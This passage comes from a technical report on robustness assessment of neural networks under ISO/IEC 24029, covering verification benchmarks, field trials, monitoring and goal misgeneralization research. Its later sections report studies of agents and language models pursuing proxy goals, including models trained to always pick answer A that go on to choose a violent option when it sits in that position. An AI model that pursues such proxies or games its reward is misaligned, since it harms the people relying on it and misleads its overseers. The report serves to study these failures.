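| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
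| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. VGGNet-16 has almost 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet the tool proved all 18 of its properties, which covered perturbations ranging from a change to a single pixel to a small change to all 150,528 input values. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, include operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. They were difficult even though the benchmark's designers had made them shallow and narrow so that tools could handle them. The designers also left out images that a simple method could verify, so 123 of 200 understates how often a proof succeeds on an ordinary image.

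A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but this result is doubtful. The benchmark's designers had mostly excluded images with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly reported "proved" every time could still get a full score. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's results on other benchmarks.

For the traffic sign networks, the winner found many counterexamples but no proofs. These networks use weights that are mostly 1 or −1, which saves memory and energy in a car. The best of them reads 96% of German test signs correctly, so its accuracy alone would not reveal the weakness that the counterexamples show.

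The results on aircraft parts suggest that, at least for networks of this size, Windmann and colleagues are too broad in their complaint that formal methods do not suit most industrial networks. The aircraft networks process sensor readings over time, much like the penicillin sensor, and seven tools settled all 62 problems, including some with changes of up to 40% to a few of the readings.

Many of the proofs cover only very small changes. In a benchmark on indoor robots, the winner proved 93 of 100 properties about whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves. In these properties, the camera shifts by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre or rotates by as little as 0.00025 degrees. A robot's camera shakes far more than that whenever the robot drives.

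Engineers also have to find a mathematical substitute for conditions such as rain. Part 2 refers to verifying robustness against environmental changes through "relevant proxy specifications". Some of the competitors' problems use a second network that generates distorted images, and the tool proves that the classifier correctly classifies every image the generator can produce within a given range. This covers more realistic changes than altering each pixel separately, but only to the extent that the generator's distortions resemble real ones.

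### Language models and the claim about "all types"

Researchers have begun to apply similar methods to small language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers BERT-tiny, which has 4.4 million parameters, and the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The aim is to certify that tiny changes do not alter the model's answer or the next word it predicts. For BERT-tiny, the changes affect the numbers that represent the words, not the words themselves. The method relies on a safety multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, some certificates were false. With 2.0, there were no false certificates in the 450 cases tested, but the share of cases certified fell from 54% to 40% for changes of one size. Because the evidence for the multiplier is experimental, these certificates are weaker than a proof.

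A language model also produces text one word at a time, partly at random, so a proof about the next word does not cover a whole reply. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes adapting existing methods for such random sequences to large language models as an open challenge. It bounds the probability of rare unsafe behaviour instead of proving that such behaviour cannot happen. Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to define "unsafe" mathematically.

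In Part 2, ISO/IEC acknowledges that formal methods can have problems with scale but calls them "still applicable to all types of neural networks". An assessor needs a conclusive result for a particular network and for changes of a realistic size. By that standard the claim was too strong in 2023, and it still is, though tools can now handle much more than the early solvers could. Any network is a formula, so an engineer can apply some version of interval arithmetic to it, but the result may be inconclusive, as it was for the two-unit network above with movements of 0.1.

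For now, it is more realistic for a developer to verify a small network that runs alongside a large language model than the model itself. One VNN-COMP benchmark has two such networks, each with about 4,000 parameters. They could filter messages to a chatbot, for example by detecting when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. For each test sentence, the benchmark's designers generated rewordings, used a language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers, and drew a box around the resulting points. The winning tool proved that the filter was correct everywhere in 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. The proofs do not cover wordings whose numbers lie outside the boxes, which a user could still choose.

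## Empirical methods: field trials, later testing, benchmarks and monitoring

Empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement. People can use them to find conditions that nobody thought to include in a proof or a dataset. Part 1 presents them as a complement for cases where statistical and formal methods are not sufficient or viable. For example, no dataset can show whether a nurse with forty patients waiting will retake a blurred photograph when a program asks.

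The contents list of Part 1 divides empirical methods into field trials, a posteriori testing and benchmarking, but ISO/IEC defines only field trials in its list of terms. The bibliography in the Russian national edition, *ГОСТ Р 70462.1-2022/ISO/IEC TR 24029-1-2021* (2022), gives some idea of what the drafters had in mind. It includes trials of automated border control at Stansted Airport, a robot at a train station, and six programs that advised Irish farmers when to spray their wheat. The medical studies below illustrate the three methods, but only the first, from Thailand, is in that bibliography.

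### Field trials

ISO/IEC defines a field trial as a "trial of a new system in actual situations for which it is intended", possibly with a restricted group of users. According to a note, the situation includes the process of usage as well as the environment, so the trial also covers how people use the system.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They observed eleven Thai clinics, interviewed the nurses, and found several social and environmental factors that affected the network's performance and the nurses' work. An overlapping team, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), then measured real-world performance in Thailand's health system in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national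 screening*. This order is sensible because observation helps researchers decide what to measure.

A much larger trial took place in Swedish breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues (2026) compared this with an AI-supported method in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. As AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains, a commercial AI scored each mammogram in the AI-supported group from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

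The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. According to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women, and the rates were 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. That is the 12% cut in AusDoc's headline, but it amounts to about 82 cancers against 93:

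standard error = √(82 + 93) / 53,000 ≈ 0.00025, or 0.25 per 1,000

95% interval for the reduction = 0.21 ± 1.96 × 0.25 ≈ −0.28 to 0.70 per 1,000

The interval includes zero, so the reduction could be due to chance. The trial supports the weaker conclusion that the AI-supported method was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin chosen in advance. The strict test of a performance drop uses the same logic. The medical reference service epocrates adds that the result for sensitivity (the share of cancers that screening caught) was consistent across age groups and breast densities. This finding is the most relevant to robustness, because tumours are harder to see in dense tissue.

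Some conditions are too dangerous for a field trial, such as children running in front of a test car. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, recommend generating such scenarios in simulation first. Because a simulator never exactly matches real driving, they recommend then returning to the road gradually and correcting both the simulator and the car along the way.

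### A posteriori testing

"A posteriori" is Latin for "from what comes after", and the term normally suggests that testers judge a system's outputs after it produces them. The bibliography's works on scoring machine translation probably relate to this kind of testing. A sentence has many acceptable translations, so judging an existing translation is easier than specifying the right one beforehand.

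A study in Dominica, *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy*, shows how such a test can work. A human grader assessed patients in the field, and the researchers analysed the AI's grades separately so that the AI could not influence the grader. They expected it to catch 93% of the patients who needed referral, wanted a margin of error of 5 points, and expected 3 in 10 patients to need referral:

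patients with the disease = 1.96² × 0.93 × 0.07 / 0.05² ≈ 100

patients to screen = 100 / 0.3 ≈ 333

A similar calculation for patients without the disease gave 461. The researchers took the larger figure and added 46 patients to allow for unusable photographs.

Keeping the AI out of the field made the comparison cleaner, but it also meant the researchers could not use the program's quality check, which normally prompts the technician to retake a poor photograph. They also left out patients whose photographs the field grader had found unusable in both eyes. Their results therefore apply only to patients with usable photographs, although poor photographs are an obvious test of such a system's robustness.

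Testers can also change a condition on purpose. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras on the Performance* compares an algorithm with human graders on 19,408 photographs from eight types of camera. The algorithm did better than the graders on all eight. Like the Swedish result on breast density, this compares the algorithm with people and doesn't establish that its performance stays level across conditions. An algorithm that scored 95% with one camera and 80% with another would still beat graders who scored 90% and 70%, even though its own score fell by 15 points.

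### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed test that many developers run on their own systems to compare results. Tamponi and colleagues mention RobustBench for adversarial attacks, WILDS for distribution shifts, and OpenAI Gym for reinforcement learning agents. Benchmark scores are reproducible, so benchmarking could equally count as a statistical method. It is presumably classed as empirical because people must judge what to include and how to read the ranking.

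That judgement matters more than it may seem. Suppose 60% of a benchmark's altered photographs have digital noise and 40% have fog. Network A reads 96% of the noisy signs and 81% of the foggy ones, and network B reads 85% and 90%:

score of A = 0.6 × 96 + 0.4 × 81 = 90%

score of B = 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 90 = 87%

Network A ranks first, but a carmaker that sells in a foggy region should choose B. Tamponi and colleagues also warn that benchmarks can become obsolete within months, far faster than ISO/IEC can revise a standard. They see regulatory sandboxes as a useful complement. These are controlled environments under Article 57 of the AI Act, where a national authority supervises companies as they test systems in real or nearly real conditions.

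### Why empirical results are hard to reproduce

Subjective assessment makes empirical results hard to reproduce, because experts can disagree even about whether a photograph is usable. In *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening by ophthalmic clinical officers*, one grader judged 105 retinal photographs unusable. A second grader found 46 of them usable, and a third found 34. If an assessor excludes unusable photographs from a test, the photographs that remain depend on who graded them.

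Statisticians measure such disagreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The second and third graders both rated 96 of the photographs and agreed on 78, or 81.3%. Given how often each answered "usable", they would have agreed on 51.2% by chance, so kappa is (0.813 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512) ≈ 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is fairly typical. *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images* cites values of 0.58 and 0.64 among retinal specialists, and an earlier study in which one grader's agreement with their own previous answers was 0.48.

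Because of such disagreement, ISO/IEC advises combining empirical methods with statistical ones. One way is to calculate kappa, which shows how far to trust the experts' opinions. Another is to record a judgement so that others can reuse it. For *Reproduction study using public data*, which tried to reproduce an eye-disease algorithm, a researcher who was not a licensed ophthalmologist graded the quality of all the photographs and published the grades with the code. Anyone can now repeat the test with the same grades, though the grades may be wrong.

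### Monitoring a system in use

A system's surroundings continue to change after a trial ends. The Part 3 draft extends robustness assessment over the system's whole life, from inception to retirement. While a network is in use, the organisation "shall" regularly collect data that represents its actual use and test it against the same thresholds as in validation. The aim is to check that the domain of use is still compatible with the one the developers validated. If it isn't, Ullrich and colleagues suggest narrowing the permitted use or changing the system.

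Reusing the thresholds prevents a developer from relaxing the limit as the network gets worse, but the draft doesn't specify the baseline for later drops. Suppose the limit is 3 points and accuracy falls from 94% to 92%, 90% and 88% in three yearly checks. The network passes every check if each result is compared with the previous year's, but fails the second if results are compared with the original 94%, because accuracy has then fallen 4 points. The original accuracy is clearly the better baseline. The draft also requires any later re-evaluation to repeat the original validation and document how the network and its domain have changed, which should expose a slow decline.

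The draft doesn't set how often to check, which depends on the risk. As a rough example, if a network handles 10,000 inputs a day and a fault raises its error rate from 2% to 7%, it makes 500 extra errors a day. With checks every 90 days, the fault lasts 45 days on average before anyone finds it and causes 22,500 extra errors. With weekly checks, it lasts 3.5 days on average and causes 1,750.

Frequent accuracy checks help only if somebody already knows the right answers. In breast screening, a missed cancer may not be found for two years, so even a weekly calculation of the interval cancer rate would measure old decisions. An organisation can check much sooner whether the inputs have changed, but that check does not show whether the answers are still right.

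Some networks continue to learn while in use. For these, the draft requires tests on both the new data and the old, and a record of the results. Suppose the German speech recogniser learns from Austrian users, with these invented results:

| Speakers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 93% | 88% |
| Austria | 75% | 90% |
| Equal mix | 84% | 89% |

The overall figure improves by 5 points while the recogniser becomes 5 points worse for the people it was built for. An assessor who tested only on current users could miss the decline. As Tamponi and colleagues note, the AI Act also requires developers to limit feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning. In these loops, a system's biased outputs influence the data it learns from later.

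### Detecting unfamiliar input and asking for help

Under the Part 3 draft, a system can achieve robustness by handing control to an operator. If an organisation relies on this handover, the assessor can test how well the system detects unfamiliar input. ISO/IEC describes this detection as the ability to flag inputs that are completely outside the distribution of the system's input data.

Developers can look for unfamiliar inputs with Monte Carlo dropout, which the draft includes among its measures of uncertainty. They run the network several times on the same input, switching off a different random selection of units each time. If five runs on a road sign all give "50", the network's uncertainty is fairly low. If they give 50, 80, 50, 30 and 80, the car could alert the driver to take over. The repeated runs take computing time, which is scarce in a moving car.

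The harder problem is that a network can give a wrong output with high confidence. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. In the test levels it could be elsewhere, but the agent tended to keep heading right regardless of where it was. A second agent, trained on the test levels, acted as the supervisor and chose the move whenever the first agent asked for help.

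The first agent asked for help when its choice of move seemed uncertain, for example when the probability of its likeliest move fell below a threshold. Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds from the training levels. When the threshold was set so that the agent would ask 20% of the time in training, it also asked about 20% of the time in the test levels, so the measure of uncertainty barely distinguished the two.

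Asking for help improved the results over 1,000 levels, even when the agent asked rarely. But the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking equally often at random moments worked better. Trinh and colleagues also tried an anomaly detector, a program trained to recognise unusual inputs, and it did no better than asking at random.

To find out whether better timing was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs to decide when to ask. They trained both on the test levels, which a real developer could rarely do. Both programs did much better than random asking. The one that received the game's images asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the first agent's internal representation of the images, and it asked near ledges, regardless of where the coin was. They infer that the first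 agent's network does not represent the coin at all. If so, no detector that relies on the network's internal state could detect that the coin had moved.

A CoinRun level with a displaced coin is also far from "completely" outside the training data, since the ground, the monsters and the coin look the same as in training. A detector could flag every corrupted image in an assessor's test and still miss this change. An assessor should at least compare any handover rule with random handover at the same rate, because a capable supervisor can improve the results even if the detector is useless.

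### Whether the AI system or the whole arrangement is robust

Suppose a sign reader is right 70% of the time in fog. A detector flags a share r of the foggy signs at random, and a driver reads the flagged ones correctly with probability h:

overall accuracy = r × h + (1 − r) × 0.70

If the detector flags 80% of the signs and the driver gets 98% of those right, the overall accuracy is 92.4%. With the same network, accuracy falls to 78% if the driver is distracted and gets only 80% right, and to 72.8% if the driver is attentive but the detector flags only 10% of the signs.

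The overall figure is a good reason to accept handover as a safety measure, but a weaker reason to call the AI system robust. Arguably, only that figure matters to a passenger, who doesn't care whether the network or the driver read the sign. But robustness is an ability of an AI system, and ISO/IEC defines AI in Part 1 as a capability of an "engineered system", which a driver is not. The driver's contribution also depends on training, fatigue and how many seconds of warning the car gives, and a test of the detector measures none of these.

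A description is more accurate if it calls the arrangement robust and reports the network's own performance drop separately. The Swedish trial tested such an arrangement, in which an AI sorted the mammograms and radiologists read them. A hospital that bought the same AI but had no second radiologist to read mammograms with a score of 10 could not rely on the trial's results.

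## Goal misgeneralization: definition and experiments

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which a system remains capable but pursues the wrong goal. Most of its examples are simple video games. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) proposed a broader definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning, such as some language models.

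### CoinRun

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralization uses CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin at the far right, then moved the coin to random places in the test levels. The agent still handled the monsters and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

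Such an agent often hits the coin by accident, so its success rate means little without a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, and a simple program that only moves right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%. They think the trained agent may do slightly better only because it avoids monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, their agent scored almost the same.

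Langosco and colleagues also placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. When they did this in just 2% of the levels, the agent missed the coin far less often in the test, and larger shares reduced the misses further. Shah and colleagues instead changed the range of coin positions, and an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the test levels.

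### Mazes, keys and chests

In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to guide a mouse to cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around that corner. These agents still used the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large, so a little variety in training helped less than it did in CoinRun.

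In another maze experiment, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random place. The test mazes had a red line and a yellow gem, and the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a failure if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, but not if they wanted it to seek yellow things, and the training would have been the same for either goal.

In the last game, the agent needs a key to open a chest and earns a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only show how many it is carrying.

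### Two rewards that fit the same training data

In each game, at least two goals explain the agent's success in training. Langosco and colleagues call the reward the designers chose the intended objective (R) and the reward the agent appears to maximise its behavioural objective (R′). They say goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some R′ that correlates with R in training but not in the test. Both conditions are common, but whether the agent learns R′ depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn.

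Shah and colleagues have an example small enough to calculate. A program learns to book flights for Alice by finding weights that explain her past choices:

score = (price weight × price) + (stops weight × stops) + (night weight × 1 if the flight is at night)

Alice dislikes high prices, stops and night flights, so her true weights for them are −1, −5 and −3. The program learns 1, −5 and 2 instead. The table compares the two sets of weights, with prices in hundreds of dollars. The last two flights are invented.

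| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training: direct, night, price 7 | −10 | 9 |
| Training: one stop, night, price 4 | −12 | 1 |
| New: direct, day, price 3 | −3 | 3 |
| New: direct, night, price 9 | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights lead the program to pick the direct flight in training, so Alice's choice doesn't show which set is right. After training, the program books the expensive night flight.

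Armstrong and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. Let π be the agent's policy, and let π_R and π_R′ be policies that maximise R and R′. The agent's goal has misgeneralized if some R′ exists for which:

in training: π ≈ π_R′ ≈ π_R

in the test: π ≈ π_R′, but π_R′ is not close to π_R

### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues use a more elaborate definition, based on work by Laurent Orseau and colleagues (2018). It compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in one run. If the system is an "agent", it is trying to maximise some reward. If it is a "device", it follows a fixed table of reactions, such as "turn left at a wall". Each explanation averages over many possibilities, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand:

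p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × prior(R), over all rewards R considered

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × prior(d), over all devices d considered

A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the test is low and p_agent is higher than p_device on average, meaning that a goal predicts the policy's movements better than a table of reactions does.

They checked the definition on a 20 by 20 grid, where each candidate goal was to reach a particular square. In the table, a lower number means a better prediction.

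| Path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, path leads there | 5.7 | 20.8 | 99.99% |
| Goal moved, path leads to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
| Start moved, path mostly random | 72 | 69 | 6.7% |
| Goal moved, path leads to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |

The gap of 15.9 means that the path to the old place is about 8 million times as probable under the agent explanation as under the alternative. The formula therefore distinguishes a wrong goal from lost skill. However, Langosco and colleagues generated these paths by rule to imitate each kind of failure, so this check is easier than judging a trained network. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

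### The requirement that the system could have succeeded

Shah and colleagues add a condition. In their definition, a system is capable of a task in some setting if developers can tune it to do the task well there more quickly than they could train a new system from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the system is capable of the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with a different goal and not the intended one. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to "desire" it.

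Shah and colleagues' main example is an agent in a simulated 3D world that must visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, a partner that knew the order often went first, and the agent learned to follow it. They then replaced the partner with one that always chose a wrong sphere. The agent followed it past obstacles and was penalized repeatedly, scoring far lower than a policy that moves at random. The agent could observe its past rewards, so it had the information needed to notice the problem. By contrast, when they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they class as a failure of capability.

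The agent's own actions can also cause the change in conditions. In a grid game, Shah and colleagues trained an agent on runs of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present and shields were useful. In runs of 200 steps, agents destroyed most of the monsters early, but the agent trained on 25-step runs kept collecting shields it no longer needed and missed apples, the only things that earned points. An agent trained on runs of 100 steps did not have this problem.

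The definition of goal misgeneralization in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) likewise requires the agent to be robustly capable in the new conditions. Without this requirement, a system could count as having the wrong goal merely because it could not achieve the right one.

### Does every behaviour have a goal?

A sceptic can object that a proxy goal always exists, because anyone can write a reward that a given behaviour maximises. For a policy π that always takes the same action in the same state, one such reward is:

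R*(state, action) = 0 if π takes that action in that state, and −1 otherwise

The policy always scores 0 under R*, the highest possible total. Even a cleaning robot stuck against a wall therefore maximises its own R*. If R* counts as a goal, every failure in new conditions is goal misgeneralization, and the term is useless for telling one kind of failure from another.

The formal definition by Armstrong and colleagues does not exclude a robot that cleaned perfectly in training but gets stuck in a new room. If R′ is taken to be R*, the robot satisfies both lines of the definition. Only their accompanying description, in which the agent "continues to act capably", rules this case out.

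The comparison of agents and devices does better because it requires a goal to predict behaviour, not just fit it afterwards. But it excluded R* on the grid only because the candidate goals were squares to reach. If the candidates included an R* for every possible table of reactions, with the same weights as the devices, the agent explanation could predict any behaviour as well as the device explanation does. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over goals is hard to define.

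Shah and colleagues' definition relies on judgement because it requires "some non-trivial task" on which the system gets a near-optimal score, but doesn't define "non-trivial". For example, the agent with the upside-down view was very good at staying near the top of the map, and developers could perhaps have retrained it quickly. It falls outside the definition mainly because staying near the top is too trivial a task.

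Other researchers have tried to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better a goal predicts the system's choices than random guessing does. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the goal "get the cheese" has an average log-probability of −0.50, and a random guess has −0.69:

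goal-directedness = −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69. This measure gives zero for any reward the system can't affect, which rules out some trivial goals. It doesn't rule out R*, because the policy is the only one that maximises R* and so gets the highest possible score. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes one remedy, which is to give more weight to simple rewards, such as those that are zero in most states. Unlike "reach the corner", R* is usually not simple in this sense.

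In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any such measure can be objective. They ask how an observer could tell whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or not to be hungry. The same problem arises in CoinRun, where "move right" and "reach the end wall" both fit the agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues separated these two by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 runs, and each time it went straight through and kept moving right. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest value just before the wall, so even a single network may not have a single proxy goal.

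Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no definition picks out one true goal, but an engineer doesn't need one that does. "Move right" was a claim about untried levels, and the test with the permeable wall could have refuted it. Nobody can write down R* until they have seen what the policy does, so R* can't be used to predict anything. The objection therefore defeats the bare formula with R and R′, but not a claim about a simple proxy that is named in advance and then tested.

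### Lost skill, wrong rewards and shortcuts

The distinction between a wrong goal and a lost skill is not always clear, but it matters for a standard because the two failures can affect a score differently. One reader of *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization*, a forum page where Shah and colleagues discuss their paper, objects that the examples look like failures of capability. CoinRun gives this objection some support, since the study of asking for help suggested that the agent's network does not represent the coin at all, and an agent that can't perceive coins arguably lacks a skill.

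Whether CoinRun meets Shah and colleagues' definition depends on how quickly the agent could learn to get the coin. Armstrong and colleagues provide a rough answer. They trained an agent for 200 million steps, then for another 100,000 on the new levels with a reward that their software had inferred for getting the coin. It then got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. That is a clear gain from 0.05% more training, but the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. CoinRun probably meets the definition, but less clearly than the agent with the misleading partner.

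A wrongly specified reward can also lead to an unintended goal. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for each crumb it picks up and learns to spill crumbs and collect them again. It scores highly because the designers rewarded the wrong thing. The robot that drives to the table and ignores the crumbs beside the sofa has a correct reward but scores poorly on it. Langosco and colleagues note that a simple test to distinguish the two problems is how well the system scores on its training reward, which is high with a misspecified reward and low with goal misgeneralization.

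The test is harder to apply when people give the rewards. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on people's ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues first suspected goal misgeneralization, because the model might have seen few harmful questions in training and learned only to be informative. But the raters were told to put helpfulness first, so they might have rewarded the advice. Shah and colleagues suggest asking whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the model had the wrong goal. Otherwise, the ratings were at fault. One of the model's developers guessed that the raters would have disagreed with one another, so the case remains unclear.

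Image classifiers have a similar weakness. In an experiment by Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues, every training picture of a wolf had snow in it, and the classifier learned to answer "wolf" whenever it found snow. Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization with the goal "detect snow". Langosco and colleagues are more cautious, because skill and goal are difficult to separate in a classifier. Their caution seems right. Saying that a mouse has the goal of reaching the corner helps predict its route through each new maze, which a table of reactions would predict badly. The rule "if snow, answer wolf" already predicts the classifier's answers, so calling it a goal adds no new prediction.

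### How rare can the revealing cases be?

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how many training levels must separate the two goals. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended one, such as a maze with the cheese in the corner. Let α be the share of training levels that do distinguish the goals, and let the score for a level run from 0 to 1. A policy that pursues the proxy loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on these, so its average loss in training is:

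loss ≤ α × 1 + (1 − α) × 0 = α

Training never finds exactly the best policy. If developers accept any policy within 0.02 of the best and α is 0.01, a policy with the wrong goal can pass.

In their experiments, a mouse trained in the standard way went to the corner instead of the cheese unless about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. Their version of keys and chests also needed about 10% unusual examples. When the false target was a dish that usually had the cheese on it, 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule, and a developer can't assume that a few unusual training examples have ruled out a proxy goal.

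### Maze agents with consistent preferences

It would make little sense to speak of an agent's goals if it behaved erratically whenever it met something new. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents behave this way. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, then trained 96 of them on another object. They then offered every agent each of 276 pairs of objects 100 times and recorded which object it reached first.

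To check for consistency, they gave each object a score for each agent and assumed:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

For example, if A scores 2 points more than B, the agent should choose A 88% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest, correctly identifying the more popular object in 89.7% of those pairs. This is strong evidence that goals don't exist only in hindsight, at least for small agents like these.

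The experiment shows where unintended preferences can come from, but it does not quite show goal misgeneralization, because nobody had specified which of two unfamiliar objects an agent should prefer. Agents still preferred features of their first target after training on another one. Shape usually influenced their choices more than colour, whereas the agent of Langosco and colleagues preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Developers therefore can't rely on a general rule about which feature a network will favour.

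### Language models

Shah and colleagues found an early example in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten sample dialogues in which a computer works out sums such as x + y − 3 after asking for the values of the two unknowns. Gopher generalised correctly to sums with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it asked pointless questions, such as what the value of 6 was, before giving the answer. It had apparently learned the goal of asking at least one question. Since it could still do the arithmetic, this fits their definition, though the harm is slight.

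In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran an experiment closer to CoinRun. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on 1,266 multiple-choice maths problems in which the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but a model could earn the same reward by solving the problem or by simply choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the answers in random positions. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right. When trained with shuffled answers, the same model got 67% right. Larger Qwen models were mostly unaffected, but Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, so size alone does not prevent the problem.

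The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so one can check whether they had kept their skill. In one problem, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out a price difference of $2, which was option D, but then answered A. Mishra and colleagues counted such cases in two ways, using a program that compares the last number in the reasoning with the right answer and using another language model as judge. The table shows the share of test problems with correct reasoning and a wrong choice.

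| Model | Number check: shuffled → always A | Judge: shuffled → always A |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% → 28.6% | 11.4% → 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% → 19.3% | 5.7% → 65.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% → 15.6% | 2.2% → 29.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% → 1.7% | 2.5% → 5.4% |

The two counts differ widely, especially for Qwen2.5-3B, so the exact share is uncertain. Even by the stricter count, some models could still solve many of the problems they got wrong.

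Qwen2.5-1.5B also came to favor option A on other subjects. It chose A for 77% of 50 general-knowledge questions, up from 27%. Because it had learned to prefer a position rather than violence, its choice between earning money by killing people and by honest work depended on the order of the options. It chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B.

Mishra and colleagues present this as goal misgeneralization in a language model. The reward was correct throughout, and the example meets the capability condition, at least where the reasoning is right. It is weaker on the goal condition, because "choose A" is hardly a non-trivial task and a one-line program could do it. The example is more like the snow classifier than the mouse that finds its way to the corner.

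Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, planted the failure on purpose. They put one of two labels, A or B, in front of the same set of multiple-choice questions. They then trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer half the time as "Alice", who is right on A and refuses on B, and half the time as "Bob", who does the reverse. Finally, they rewarded correct answers to A questions only. If w is the probability that the model answers as Alice, its average reward on those questions is:

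average reward = w × (Alice's accuracy) + (1 − w) × 0

Training therefore pushes w towards 1. Training on A raised accuracy on A from 40% to 63% and lowered accuracy on B from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical. Training on B had the opposite effect.

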